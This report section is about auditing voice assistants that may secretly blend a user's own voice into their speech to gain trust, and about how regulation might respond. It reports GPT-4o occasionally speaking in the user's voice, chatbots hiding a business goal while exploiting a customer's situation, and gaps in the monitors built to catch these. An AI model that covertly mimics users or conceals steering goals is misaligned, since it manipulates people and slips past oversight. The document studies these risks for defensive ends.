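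### The adaptation score

Suppose n test users send the same request. Let uᵢ be the voice of user i, oᵢ the voice in which the assistant answers that user, and s the similarity between two voices, such as the cosine similarity of their voiceprints. The adaptation score is

A = mean of s(oᵢ, uᵢ) − mean of s(oᵢ, uⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

The score measures how much more the answers resemble the user who received them than they resemble the other users. If everyone hears the same stock voice, the score is zero, even if that voice happens to sound like one user's.

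The table gives invented similarities for four male test users.

| Answer given to | Similarity to Adam | To Ben | To Carl | To David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Carl | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| David | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The answers have an average similarity of 0.51 to the user who received them and 0.39 to the others, so the score is the difference, 0.12. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor shuffles the pairings, for example by treating Adam's answer as if Carl had received it, and recalculates the score. Four answers can be paired with four users in 24 ways, and the true pairing scores highest. If the assistant ignored users' voices, this would happen one time in 24, or about 4%. With 20 users there are too many pairings to try, so the auditor would test perhaps 10,000 at random. If only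 30 of them scored as high as the true pairing, the p-value would be about 0.003.

The comparison with other users matters because an assistant's voice can change for reasons unrelated to matching. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes an open speech model trained to speak English in one person's voice and Chinese in another's. When the model was asked spoken questions in English, 59 of its 60 answers were closest to the Chinese speaker's voice. An auditor who checked only whether the voice changed when users spoke might have mistaken this for adaptation. The adaptation score would stay near zero because every user heard a similar voice.

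An assistant can get a positive score without matching individual voices. Suppose it gives every man one stock voice and every woman another, and each user's voice has a similarity of 0.4 to the stock voice for their own gender and 0.1 to the other. With ten men and ten women, the score is about 0.16. The assistant has adapted to gender but has not copied anyone's timbre. To look for finer matching, the auditor should calculate the score separately for men and women, and shuffle only within each group. The same applies to accent and age.

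The score would also miss adaptation that doesn't make the assistant resemble the user, such as a British accent that the system learned would impress a student in New York. To detect this, the auditor could give each test voice two accounts and check whether the assistant's voice is more similar across those two accounts than across accounts with different test voices. With only one account per test voice, a system that assigned each new account a random voice would seem to be adapting. *Who Gets the Mic?* (2025) is a partial precedent. It tested whether Bark, a speech generator that chooses a speaker if the user doesn't, picked a male or female voice for texts containing particular names and professions. An audit of adaptation would vary the user's voice instead of the text.

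Auditors can test for mimicry by measuring how closely the assistant's pace, pitch or loudness matches the user's. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) already tracks these features in the speech of several models, but as a sign of conversational skill. It reports that GPT-4o speaks faster and at a higher pitch after a user interrupts. In an audit, fast talkers might interrupt more often, so the assistant could seem to copy their pace when it was only reacting to interruptions. The test users should therefore speak at different speeds but interrupt at the same points.

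Matching may also take time to develop. An assistant that learns from a customer's reactions would have none to learn from on the first day, so the auditor should repeat the test over several weeks and have the accounts react the same way throughout.

### What software measures and what people hear

A program can rate two voices as similar when people hear them as different. In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgements about whether two recordings came from the same person. When one recording was a clone of the other's speaker, listeners answered "different" 41% of the time. Part of this is ordinary human error, because they also answered "different" for 31% of pairs of genuine recordings of the same person. Listeners disagree with each other, which limits how much of the variation in their judgements any model could explain. The best of 11 speech models explained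 61% of that explainable variation.

A program's accuracy at telling speakers apart is a poor guide to whether it suits an audit of voice similarity. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained speaker-recognition models in 35 ways and compared the models' similarity scores with people's ratings of how similar different speakers sounded. A model's error rate in recognising speakers had almost no correlation (0.07) with how well its scores agreed with those ratings.

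The number of independent dimensions a model used to distinguish speakers mattered much more. Models that used many agreed less with human ratings than those that used only a few. When the researchers cut one model's voiceprints from 192 numbers to three, its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.74. But voiceprints this short recognised speakers poorly, with error rates of 13% or more. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) also found only partial agreement with human ratings across 43 models, and the level of agreement varied widely between models.

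Jaggy and colleagues found that the gap is even wider for people's own voices. Faces raise the same problem. In *Visual similarity for socially interactive agents that support self-awareness*, Da Silva, Hilpert and colleagues (2023) made avatars from photographs of 33 people, then altered five features, such as jaw width and nose shape, by half or all of the range the software allowed. Participants saw less of themselves in the most altered avatars than in the unaltered ones. An auditor could use faces with known alterations like these to check a face-comparison program before relying on it.

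Computed voice similarity can help an auditor find out whether a system adapts to its users. If a company blends voiceprints, the blend may show up in the auditor's measurements even if nobody can hear it. But a high adaptation score doesn't mean that users perceive a resemblance, and a score of zero doesn't rule one out, because people may recognise a rhythm or intonation that the voiceprint leaves out. The auditor should therefore compare voices with several programs and also ask listeners. A listener could hear one answer and recordings of two test users, without knowing which user received the answer, and say which one it sounds more like. If the assistant doesn't match voices, listeners should pick the user who received the answer about half of the time.

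Such a panel has to be fairly large. In Tang and Groh's data, averages of about 10 judgements per pair of recordings had a reliability of 0.58 (1 is perfect) for clones of the same speaker. Averages of about 40 judgements per pair had a reliability of 0.87 for genuine recordings of the same speaker.

An auditor who asks customers whether their assistant sounds like them may miss blended voices, because people don't always recognise a voice that is partly their own. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) cloned 21 people's voices, blended each clone in 1% steps with the voice of someone of the same gender and similar age, and had participants rate from 1 to 7 how much each blend sounded like their own voice. The average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 once the other person's share reached 35.2%. By that measure, Daniel would tend to recognise a voice only if it were at least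 about 65% his, and his assistant's voice is only half his.

This threshold depends on the quality of the cloning. Participants rated their real recordings 6.74 on average but their unblended clones only 4.36, so even a small change could push the rating below 4. With better clones, people might recognise themselves in weaker blends. On the other hand, these participants were listening for their own voices, which customers don't normally do. Older participants tended to recognise themselves in weaker blends, but this result was barely significant and based on only 17 people. The distance between voiceprints did not predict a person's threshold, so an auditor can't calculate from a voiceprint whether a particular customer would notice.

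### A trial with right and wrong advice

Once an auditor knows that an assistant adapts, a randomised trial can test whether the adaptation changes how often people follow its advice. Half of the participants hear a voice matched to their own, and half hear a neutral one. As with blended faces, the neutral voice should contain as much of another participant's voice as the matched voice contains of the listener's own. Within each half, some participants get correct advice and others get advice that the researchers know is wrong. The researchers record who follows the advice.

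A trial of voice matching could build on Akbulut and colleagues' financial experiment. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, talked to a chatbot, and divided the money again. They believed they could then stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their decision. The funds were fictitious, and the researchers debriefed participants afterwards. In the new trial, one fund could be clearly worse than the other because of its fees.

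Suppose the trial produced these invented results:

| Voice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Matched | 85% | 40% | 45 points |

Matching makes people follow more right advice and more wrong advice, but the effect is larger for wrong advice, so they are worse at telling the two apart.

Whether the matched voice improves people's decisions depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 10% of its advice is wrong, people make the right choice, by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, 79% of the time with the neutral voice and 82.5% of the time with the matched voice. People do equally well with either voice when a third of the advice is wrong, and worse with the matched voice when more than a third is wrong. This counts all mistakes as equally serious. If following bad advice does more harm than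 ignoring good advice, the matched voice becomes worse than the neutral one at a lower error rate.

Most of the change in this example is a greater readiness to accept anything. Psychologists separate this from the ability to tell right from wrong with the measure

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In the example, d′ falls only from 1.37 to 1.29. A small fall like this would suggest that the matched voice mainly makes people less cautious, and does less to confuse them about which advice is good. A warning to check all recommendations might then be a reasonable remedy.

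The number of people needed in each group to detect a change from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

| Change to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 75% to 85% | About 250 |
| 75% to 80% | About 1,100 |
| Right advice in the example, 80% to 85% | About 900 |
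| Wrong advice in the example, 30% to 40% | About 350 |
| The 5-point gap between those two increases | About 2,300 |

An audit needs roughly four times as many people to detect a change half as large. From a starting point of 75%, the trust game with cloned voices could reliably have detected only a rise to about 90% or more.

The last row matters most for overreliance because it tests whether matching affects people's reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice. With four groups, this test would need more than 9,000 people, which is expensive but possible, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101. Researchers could use fewer people if each made several decisions. But someone who notices one mistake may distrust the assistant's later advice, so the first decision would provide the cleanest evidence.

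A result from one setting may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that the chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and that people in India often responded differently from people in the UK and US. A test in which people choose a food supplement therefore wouldn't show that a matched voice is harmless when they choose a pension.

### Evaluations published in 2026

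The main 2026 evaluations of sycophancy and manipulation do not test the assistant's own voice or face. Akbulut and colleagues, whose methods Google DeepMind used to assess Gemini 3 Pro, studied only text and suggested audio and video for future research. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, covers only English text and excludes relationships that last many sessions, where an assistant would have the most opportunity to adapt. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) adds images, but only as input for the model to interpret, and does not test audio or video.

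Yao and colleagues come closest to auditing hidden adaptation, with 4,319 audio questions, but they score only the model's answers. A better test could combine methods from two other studies. *The Voice Behind the Words* varies the user's voice, and Tang and Groh compare voices with human judgements.

### What only the company can see

Comparing matched users can show that a voice changes but not why. To help explain the change, an inspector could check company records for which signals reach the software that generates the voice or avatar. In many assistants, one model writes the answer and a separate synthesiser reads it aloud. The synthesiser needs the text and a voice setting. If it also receives Daniel's voiceprint, estimated age or purchase history, the voice could adapt to him. The inspector could then replace Daniel's voiceprint with Omar's, leave everything else unchanged, and listen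 for a difference.

This is harder with models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni, which process the user's speech directly instead of a transcript. The user's voice is always part of the input, so the inspector can't tell from a list of inputs whether the model uses it to shape its own voice, and would still need the matched-user test.

Records of product experiments would show what the company rewards. Companies often give randomly chosen customers different versions of a product and keep the version that does best, but "best" could mean more purchases, longer conversations, higher ratings or fewer requests to repeat something. When Ruth's assistant switches to an American accent, the measure behind the switch would help show whether the company wanted her to understand more or to buy more. The records would also show whether the company ever checked that the recommendations people accepted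 were good. The inspector should also ask whether the software chooses a version for each customer separately, because an average across customers would hide this.

Outsiders seldom see such records. Morosini and colleagues note that companies treat their algorithms and user data as trade secrets, so independent auditors can usually only send inputs and observe outputs. Regulators may have stronger powers, but an audit without those powers can miss a lot. New test accounts have no purchase history, so they won't trigger an adaptation that depends on one. A company may also try a feature on a few customers first. If it matches voices for 1% of accounts, an auditor with 50 accounts has only about a 40% chance of including one of them. With 300 accounts the chance is about 95%, but the auditor would have to examine the accounts individually, because about three matched voices would barely change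 the average.

A hidden goal can be hard to trace even in text. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots that businesses use to advise customers. In one example, a customer short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

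The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and trained software to find such cases. It was 79% accurate at recognising replies that exploited a customer's situation. But when the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, the software scored only 53% at detecting whether the business had set one, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. These detectors analyse only text, so they would miss a matched voice. The training method could also work for voices, though, because auditors could build assistants that deliberately match users' voices and use the recordings to develop a detector.

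### Testing with real faces and voices

An audit that uses real people's voices creates some of the risks it investigates. If a recording leaks, others could clone the speaker's voice, which the speaker can't change as they could a password. The matched-user test also sends the recordings to the company being audited, which may store them or use them for training.

Auditors can reduce the risk by using synthetic voices that don't copy a real person's. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested models with synthetic voices and then with clones of three real speakers, and found similar patterns of bias. An audit might therefore use mostly synthetic voices, with a few volunteers to check the results. However, the paper examined the models' answers, not the voices in which they spoke.

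Voice clones may also resemble some speakers more than others. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) found that, in two of three cloning systems, listeners judged clones of accented Mandarin speakers to be less like the originals than clones of standard speakers. If cloning weakens accents, an audit could wrongly conclude that an assistant doesn't adapt to them. The auditor should compare the assistant's voice with the clone it received, and also test the assistant with some real recordings of people with strong accents.

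Synthetic users can't show how people respond to a matched voice, so the trial with right and wrong advice needs real participants. Telling them in advance that they might hear their own voice would spoil the test, because they would listen for it. Shimizu and colleagues, who faced a milder version of this problem, wrote of "manipulated" voices in their consent form, avoided the word "cloning", and explained the full design at the end. In a trial of hidden matching, participants could agree beforehand to let the researchers withhold some details, then learn the truth afterward and have the right to delete their recordings and results.

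Some adaptations would involve people who never agreed to take part. *Are Familiar Voices more Trustworthy?* (Nawshin, 2023) describes how a home voice assistant could collect the voices of family and visiting friends and subtly mix them into its own. An auditor testing for this would need recordings of the customer and the relatives, and each of them would have to consent. Nawshin planned to begin with celebrity voices instead. That avoids recording anyone's family, but a familiar actor's voice may not affect the customer in the same way as a sister's.

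## What do AI companies adapt today, and what limits could they set?

An audit could start with the features that companies announce, many of which leave the choice to the user. ChatGPT's voice mode has nine voices and slows down on request, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Users of Gemini Live, the spoken version of Google's assistant, can change its speed, tone and accent, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025).

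Other changes happen automatically. GPT-Live, the model that has run ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026, listens while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or murmur "mhmm". Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* describes "affective dialog", in which the model responds to the user's tone of voice as well as their words. Someone who sounds stressed might hear a calmer, more measured voice, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live native audio more widely rolling out on Android*. This would personalize the voice without mimicking the user. Google has announced the feature, but Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* shows that other developers can build it into their products, and their customers may never hear about it.

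Those developers can adapt more than the user sees. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes voices in a range of accents and dialects, control over tone, pace and style, and custom voices for developers who apply. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists 30 voices in 24 languages. A pension company could pick an accent from such a range for each caller based on their area code, without recording anyone.

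Companion apps let people shape the whole persona. Replika users design their companion's appearance, and Character.AI users can write a character's personality. Avatar services such as Synthesia and HeyGen make a talking double of a customer from video, but the customer orders the double and usually wants it to address other people. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* describes a Google translation model that keeps the speaker's tone and rhythm. The resemblance is again the stated purpose, and the main listener is someone other than the speaker.

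None of these documents contains evidence that a product covertly matches a user's own face or voice. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that did this would have little reason to announce it, users might not notice, and the main evaluations of 2026 would not have detected it.

### When GPT-4o spoke in the user's voice

The nearest case in the documents was unintentional. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes rare instances during testing when the model answered in a voice like the user's. Because GPT-4o processes speech directly, the user's voice is part of its input. OpenAI gives the model a sample of the voice to use and trained it to keep to that sample, but it apparently sometimes continued in the user's voice instead.

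OpenAI added a separate program that checks the speech as the model produces it and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset voice. In internal tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation, including clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. Its precision was 0.96 in English, so about one alarm in 25 was false, and 0.95 in other languages, or about one in 20. OpenAI acknowledged that the program cut off more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

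These figures don't show how the check performs in everyday use. Precision depends on how many test conversations contained a wrong voice, which the system card doesn't give. If half of them did, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the check wrongly stopped about 4% of normal conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contains a wrong voice, the check would correctly stop 100 of every 100,000 conversations and wrongly stop about 4,200. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain without the number of cases. If the test included 300 wrong voices and the check caught them all, it could still miss up to about 1% of wrong voices.

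The program checks for a different speaker, so it might still accept the preset voice if that voice moved only slightly toward Daniel's or copied his pace.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o treated speakers differently, using 27 English voice samples from people in many countries. It found no variation in when the model complied or refused. But the assistant's voice was fixed, and OpenAI scored the words of the answers, so the test couldn't detect changes in how the model sounded.

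OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives no figures on how often the newer models start imitating the user's voice. Testers examined voice cloning and impersonation with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and OpenAI concluded the models followed its policy by default. That is encouraging, but a model that refuses to impersonate someone on request might still gradually imitate a voice without being asked. In the launch announcement, OpenAI says GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating a real person. Since 31 July, supported audio has also carried a watermark that software can detect. This helps identify speech as AI-generated, but Daniel could not learn from it that the voice was partly his.

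### How matching could arise without anyone intending it

A company could also end up matching voices because of how it chooses them, even if its software never compares a voice with the user's. Suppose a company has a deep voice and a light voice. Half of its 2,000 users have deep voices themselves, half have light ones, and people slightly prefer a voice like their own. Their average ratings out of 5 are:

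| Users | Assistant's deep voice | Assistant's light voice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with deep voices | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 with light voices | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Everyone | 4.1 | 4.1 |

If the company wants one voice for everybody, the ratings are tied. But if its software tries both voices on each user and keeps the one that user rates higher, it will tend to give people voices like their own. Ratings vary from one conversation to the next. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the similar voice is ahead after k conversations in each voice is

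P = Φ(0.2 · √(k/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The chance is 67% after 10 conversations in each voice, 84% after 50 and 98% after 200.

The software could learn much faster by combining users' ratings. If users sign up with information that tends to go with a deep voice, such as their gender, the software can compare groups. With 1,000 people in each group and one conversation per person in each voice, the 0.2-point preference would be more than four times its standard error. New customers could then get a similar voice on their first day.

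This system has no voiceprints, so an inspector who looked at the voice software's inputs would find only ratings and sign-up details. An audit with matched test users could also miss the problem. If every test account gave the same sign-up details and ratings, the software would have no basis for treating the users differently, however different they sounded. The company's own records of what it rewards would reveal more.

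The example assumes that people like voices that resemble their own. If they disliked such voices, the same software would give them the other voice. A company that used only averages, as in the bottom row of the table, would not match the voice to any individual user.

OpenAI's published tests of GPT-Live are of this averaged kind. In conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, designed to measure pleasantness and conversational flow, raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to the previous voice mode 75.7% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Choosing a model this way can't match voices to individuals, but it can favour a voice that pleases people in general, just as thumbs-up feedback helped favour pleasing words from GPT-4o in 2025. Pleasantness also doesn't show whether a model is good for the people who like it. On difficult prompts from real conversations about emotional reliance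 on AI, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the previous model 0.88, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. On artificial prompts, the new model did at least as well as the old one in every category.

### What the companies' own rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the Spec, the assistant should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and should push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's interests. It also must not pursue its own agenda through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

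These rules mostly concern what the assistant says, but at least one is about how it sounds. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists a rule that the model must always use the selected preset voice. This rule would keep a model that followed it from drifting into Daniel's voice, but a company could still select whichever preset sounds most like him.

OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Spec, including its guidance on personality and tone. Overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This rate covers many rules, so a model could score well and still break the one about voices.

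Anthropic's rules for its Claude models cover influence more broadly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude not to flatter people, try to maximise their engagement or reliance, or exploit psychological weaknesses. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign. This test is close to asking whether the user would endorse the influence after learning about it, and it could apply to a voice as easily as to an argument. Anthropic's summary of the document ranks ethical behaviour, including honesty, above helpfulness, so a user's enjoyment of a voice would not excuse a deception.

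But the constitution guides Claude, which may not control the voice. If one program writes the answer and another chooses how to speak it, the first may receive no information about what Daniel hears. A company that wants its rules to cover presentation has to apply them to the whole product and to the staff who run its voice experiments.

In its documents on Gemini's voice, Google explains what developers and users can do with it and presents responding to a user's tone as an improvement. It addresses manipulation in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. Since September 2025 the framework has covered models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm. It does not cover everyday flattery, and a voice matched to the user that sold a few more people an overpriced fund would fall far below its threshold.

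### Limits on the voice itself

A fixed set of voices, like ChatGPT's, rules out clones and blends, but a company could still match each user with the voice in the set closest to their own. If the similarity between a user's voice and a stock voice averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the closest of nine voices would have a similarity of about 0.42, and the closest of 30 about 0.51. On the curve that Jaggy and colleagues fitted to their trust ratings, the predicted rating would rise from 0.53 for a random voice to 0.58 for the closest of nine and 0.61 for the closest of 30. Matching from nine voices would therefore give well over half the gain of matching from 30. To prevent matching, the company would also have to let users choose a voice, or assign voices without using any information about users.

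A small set of voices is worse for people who need something unusual. Hearing loss in old age usually affects high pitches first, so some people can follow a low voice better. A listener may also struggle with every accent offered.

Another option is to block speech that sounds too much like the user. A simple cut-off would cause trouble for people who happen to sound like a stock voice. If Omar's voice has a similarity of 0.85 to it and the software blocks anything above 0.8, he can't use the assistant's ordinary voice at all. It would be better to block speech according to how much closer it has moved to the user:

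rise = s(output, user) − s(preset, user)

Omar's rise is zero when he hears the unaltered stock voice. In the earlier example with three-number voiceprints, Daniel's voice had a similarity of 0.36 to the stock voice and 0.82 to the blend. His rise is therefore 0.46, and the software would block the blend.

The drawback is that the company needs a voiceprint of every user, the same data it would need to match their voices. OpenAI's check for GPT-4o compares the output with the preset voice instead, so it does not need users' voiceprints. I would prefer that approach for most products, if the company makes it sensitive enough to catch partial blends.

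Both kinds of check need exceptions. Some people record their voice before an illness such as motor neurone disease takes it away, and later speak through a clone of it. A ban on output that resembles the user would stop them from using that clone. It would also block translation tools designed to keep the speaker's tone.

### Limits on when the voice can change

A company could change the voice only when the user asks. Gemini Live already works this way for speed, and 9to5Google's *Gemini Live is now more ‘adaptive and expressive’ on Android, iOS* describes this as good for accessibility because people can set a pace they find comfortable and easy to understand. But some people who most need slower speech may not know they can ask for it, or may find it hard to ask, for example after a stroke. The assistant could offer once, "Would you like me to speak more slowly?", and remember the answer.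 It could make a similar offer to Ruth when she keeps asking it to repeat itself.

An AI would also need the user's permission to switch to a calmer voice automatically. Someone in distress might benefit from this but be too upset to look for the setting, so a company could ask during set-up, when the person is more likely to be able to think about it.

A company should change only what the person asked it to. If Daniel asks for a slower voice, his request doesn't justify changing the voice's timbre.

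Visible controls would help people notice and reverse changes they didn't request. A settings page could list the current voice, pace and persona, show when each last changed and what information the change relied on, and include a button to restore the original settings. Grace could see that her companion's humour had shifted over six months because the new style kept her talking, and decide whether to keep it. But many people never open a settings page, and a blind user or someone with a screenless speaker would need the same information aloud. Spoken notices take time, and if the assistant announced every small change of pace, people would soon stop listening.

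Any notice would also have to be specific. If the company hasn't tested whether matched voices make people follow more bad advice, it can only tell Daniel that the voice now sounds more like him.

Stricter rules might apply to medical, financial and political advice, where a mistake can do serious harm or affect other people. The assistant could stop adapting its presentation when one of these subjects comes up. However, topics are hard to separate. If Ruth asks whether she should sell her house to live near her daughter, she is asking about both her family and her savings. Changing the voice mid-conversation would also be unsettling, and it might come too late. If Daniel has chatted about football with a matched voice for months, he may keep trusting the assistant when it switches to the stock voice to discuss his pension.

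For these reasons, the limit would work better in products built for one purpose. A bank could use the same set of voices for all its customers and never adjust them to raise sales. A general assistant would have to avoid hidden matching in every conversation, since almost any could turn to money or health.

Banning all adaptation in these areas would harm some people. A patient who needs slow speech or a familiar accent needs it most when the assistant explains how many tablets to take. The ban should exempt any pace, volume or accent that the patient has chosen as an aid to understanding. It could still cover timbre and invented backgrounds, which usually do little for comprehension.

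### Limits on what training rewards

The limits described so far restrict how software may use a preference for resemblance. A company could also stop rewarding that preference by choosing the voices people understand best instead of those they like most. It could ask listeners to repeat a recommendation in their own words, or test whether they reject one that is clearly wrong. Software that learned from those results would favour Daniel's own timbre only if it helped him understand or judge the advice.

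This costs more than counting ratings, because people rate conversations for free, while a good test of comprehension needs questions and volunteers. Ratings can also catch problems that a comprehension test would miss, such as a voice that is clear but so grating that people stop using the assistant. And a company might replace ratings with a measure that only looks more objective. If it rewards completed tasks, and buying the managed fund counts as one, the software could learn to persuade people to buy the fund.

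Less drastically, a company could keep the ratings but use them only to choose voices for everyone. In the example with equal groups, this produced a tie. With 200 deep-voiced users and 1,800 light-voiced ones, the deep voice would average 4.02 and the light voice 4.18. The company would choose the light voice, which the minority likes less. That may be a small loss if it is only a matter of taste, but a serious one if the minority can't easily follow the voice. The company could reduce the problem by offering both voices and letting people pick.

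Pooling would prevent the software from learning each person's preference, but the software could still select a stock voice that makes everyone less careful. A company would have to test for that separately, using both right and wrong advice. It might then have to give up a voice that its customers prefer, and could lose the next head-to-head comparison to a competitor that kept such a voice.

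## What can regulators do?

A law would apply to all competitors, so a company that gave up a persuasive voice would not be at a disadvantage. Lawmakers do not appear to have written any rule specifically for assistants that resemble their users, but several laws cover part of the problem. They restrict manipulation, require companies to disclose that an agent is a machine, protect face and voice data, or regulate companion apps.

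### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met. A company must supply or use the system. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

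If the company behind Daniel's assistant also served customers in the EU, its blended voice might well count as a manipulative technique. One of the guidelines' examples of manipulation is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Blending a customer's voice into a sales agent's is similar. It is hard to call the voice subliminal, though, because Daniel hears it and misses only the resemblance. The ban might apply even if nobody planned the blend. The guidelines extend it to systems that learn to manipulate because training on human feedback rewarded it, although they exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

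The condition about distortion is harder to meet. The guidelines describe a substantial impact on behaviour, "rather than a minor influence". A higher trust rating alone could not meet this condition, because it is not a decision. Suppose that 40% of people followed bad advice from a matched voice, compared with 30% from a neutral one. Among 1,000 customers who got the bad advice, 100 more would follow it because of the matched voice. But authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group, and the average customer would have made the same choice with either voice. The guidelines allow authorities to consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalized, but a trial can't show which 100 people the voice swayed.

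The harm to those 100 people could be significant. If $20,000 grows by 5% a year before fees, after 20 years it becomes about $51,600 in an index fund that charges 0.15%, but only about $39,800 in the managed fund that charges 1.5%. Each person would lose nearly $12,000. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act on the European Commission's website, includes harms that accumulate over time as significant harm. A voice that led someone to buy slightly more expensive headphones would cause far less than significant harm.

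A modest rise in trust would therefore not break the ban, and even a modest rise in bad decisions probably would not. The European Commission favours a narrow reading because the ban carries the Act's highest fines. Its guidelines also exclude companion apps whose humanlike design makes them more appealing and engaging, unless they are reasonably likely to cause serious harm, such as unhealthy dependency. The EU's courts have final authority and could read the ban more broadly.

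A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness after her husband's death may have helped Grace's companion keep her talking, but the guidelines exclude loneliness from this ban because anyone can experience it. Unless her age or a disability made her vulnerable, Grace would have to rely on the first ban and show that the app was likely to cause her significant psychological harm.

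### Consumer protection law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive sets a lower bar because, as the European Commission points out, it doesn't require significant harm. It bans practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities don't have to prove that anyone changed their mind. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision, so the directive can apply when everything an assistant says is true. But a voice that sways only one customer in ten may escape this directive too, because it also judges practices by their effect on the average consumer.

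In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. This standard suits matched voices better than a test based on the average person. Daniel could also hardly avoid an influence he didn't know about. The commission would still need evidence that the voice caused losses, and the company could reply that the voice also leads people to follow good advice.

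A regulator could instead argue that the company deceived customers by not telling them about the blend. It would have to show that the omission was material, meaning that the missing information was likely to affect customers' choices. Voters' reactions to finding their own face in a candidate's picture suggest that some customers would care, but not that they would have rejected the fund.

The EU is also planning a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for digital products. In 2025, the European Commission consulted the public on topics including manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalization. A rule on personalized sales agents would fit in this act, and could cover influence too weak to fall under Article 5.

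### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design conversational systems so that users know they are dealing with AI. Violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on 27 July. They did not postpone the duty to inform users, but they gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add software-detectable marks to their output. That deadline has also passed.

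According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), informing users is meant to help them avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. Companion apps and systems that give financial or health advice will probably have to remind users periodically. But the notice only has to disclose that the other party is not human.

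*Digital Lyrebirds* found that knowing a voice was an AI did not weaken the effect of cloning. The cloned voice worked at least partly by making the conversation partner seem similar to the listener, and a voice can seem similar whether or not a person is behind it. Daniel could be told every ten minutes that he was talking to an AI and still trust the blended voice as much as before. US rules have the same gap. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists broader chatbot laws in California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah, but these also concern whether the user is talking to a machine.

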